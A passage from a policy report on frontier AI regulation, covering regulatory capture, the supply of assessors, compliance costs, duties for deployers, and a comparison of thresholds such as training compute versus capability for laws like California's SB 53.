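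Companies can also use their influence to weaken laws. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same bill therefore drew complaints that it would cover too many companies and that it would restrain the leaders too little, and both complaints can be true.

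Lawfare replies that every regulatory scheme risks capture, but that its design can limit the risk. It discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would bind all frontier developers by law. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Because no company would appeal a decision that suits it, appeals would protect the public from lenient decisions less than they protect companies from unfair ones. The supervisor would therefore need to be able to tighten the rules itself.

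The supply of assessors can also become a bottleneck. Amuse warns that a system with only three qualified assessors and nine-month waits could keep out newcomers as effectively as a ban. A market with three assessors would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,333, far above the merger guidelines' threshold for high concentration. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring the government to review the number of assessors, their independence and the barriers to becoming one every year. Paying assessors from a common fund, instead of letting each developer choose and pay its own, would reduce the conflict of interest.

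### Two misuses of the counts

A quarter of American businesses use AI, but almost none of them train frontier models, so rules for frontier developers would not burden many thousands of firms. A bakery that uses a chatbot, for example, has no duties under SB 53. Many of the small custom models Sacks mentioned are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, and SB 53 probably doesn't cover companies that do only a little fine-tuning. His objection would be valid against a law without that limit.

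Businesses that use AI could still bear indirect costs. Suppose five developers each spend $50 million a year on compliance and pass it all on to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August, so even if their customers paid the whole $250 million, prices would rise by about 0.24%. A business that spends $10,000 a year on AI would pay about $24 more.

Blocking or delaying a useful model could cost businesses far more than that. Adoption rates help to estimate how many businesses would have to wait, but they don't show how many would have legal duties.

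Deployers also need duties, even if there are only a few developers. The hypothetical supply chain at the start of this report had one developer and 3,000 business customers. If 2% of those customers set up their systems badly, there would be 60 faulty systems even if the model passed every test, and a regulator that inspected only the developer would find none of them.

The small number of developers is a reason to give deployers lighter duties. Each developer can document how its models work and where they fail, and thousands of customers can reuse that information. Deployers would then have to assess only what they control, such as their data and how their staff oversee the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules for uses may be justified, but for frontier risks they would put rules for companies first.

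### Matching the scope to the purpose

After vetoing the AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom convened a working group of experts to advise California on frontier models. Its draft report said that different AI risks need different policies, with different criteria for whom they cover. Arnold and Bernardo agree. For example, they say lawmakers might worry more about burdening innovation in healthcare, where many small start-ups are trying to apply AI, than in frontier development, where a few large companies have stable funding.

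The working group proposed three tests for a threshold: whether a developer knows early enough that it applies, how easily someone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53's instructions for reviewing its definitions include all three. Arnold and Bernardo suggested four more. The table shows approximate ratings for three possible triggers on all seven tests.

| Test | Training compute | Company spending | Model capability |
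|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Yes | Yes, from the budget | No |
| Easy to measure | Mostly | Mostly, once the law defines AI spending | No |
| Outsiders can check | Only with the developer's records | Partly, from published accounts | Yes, after release |
| Tracks the risk | Moderately | Better for company-wide risks than for single models | Best |
| Hard to evade | Fairly | Fairly, if related companies count together | Less so, if developers can avoid testing |
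| Clear to developers | Yes, except near the threshold | Yes, except near the threshold | Often not |
| Stays accurate over time | No, without updates | No, without updates | Best |

No trigger does well on every criterion. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute to company-level thresholds for now and would pair it with capability tests. Compute would identify which models need testing, and the results would help decide which further duties apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. Using compute to trigger the duty to test helps with this problem, because a developer can't avoid the law by not knowing what its model can do.

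Arnold and Bernardo also recommend ways to narrow a law without moving its main threshold. One is to exempt models that have fallen out of use or have shown little risk after months of deployment. In California, companies that have stopped training frontier models could then drop duties that no longer serve a purpose.

They treat models distilled from larger ones separately. A developer shouldn't have to repeat paperwork for several similar models, but a rule against a dangerous use may need to cover distilled versions to be effective. New York dropped its clause on distilled models, which reduces paperwork but also leaves out some models that could pose the same danger as the originals.

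They are mainly concerned with keeping the definition up to date, because they expect any fixed one to cover the wrong models before long. They recommend regular reviews by a well-resourced body with the power to change the definition. To prevent overreach, the law would state its purpose and limit changes to models that are among the most advanced or that materially increase a specified risk. SB 53 states a purpose and requires a yearly review, but it doesn't give the reviewing department the power to change the definition.
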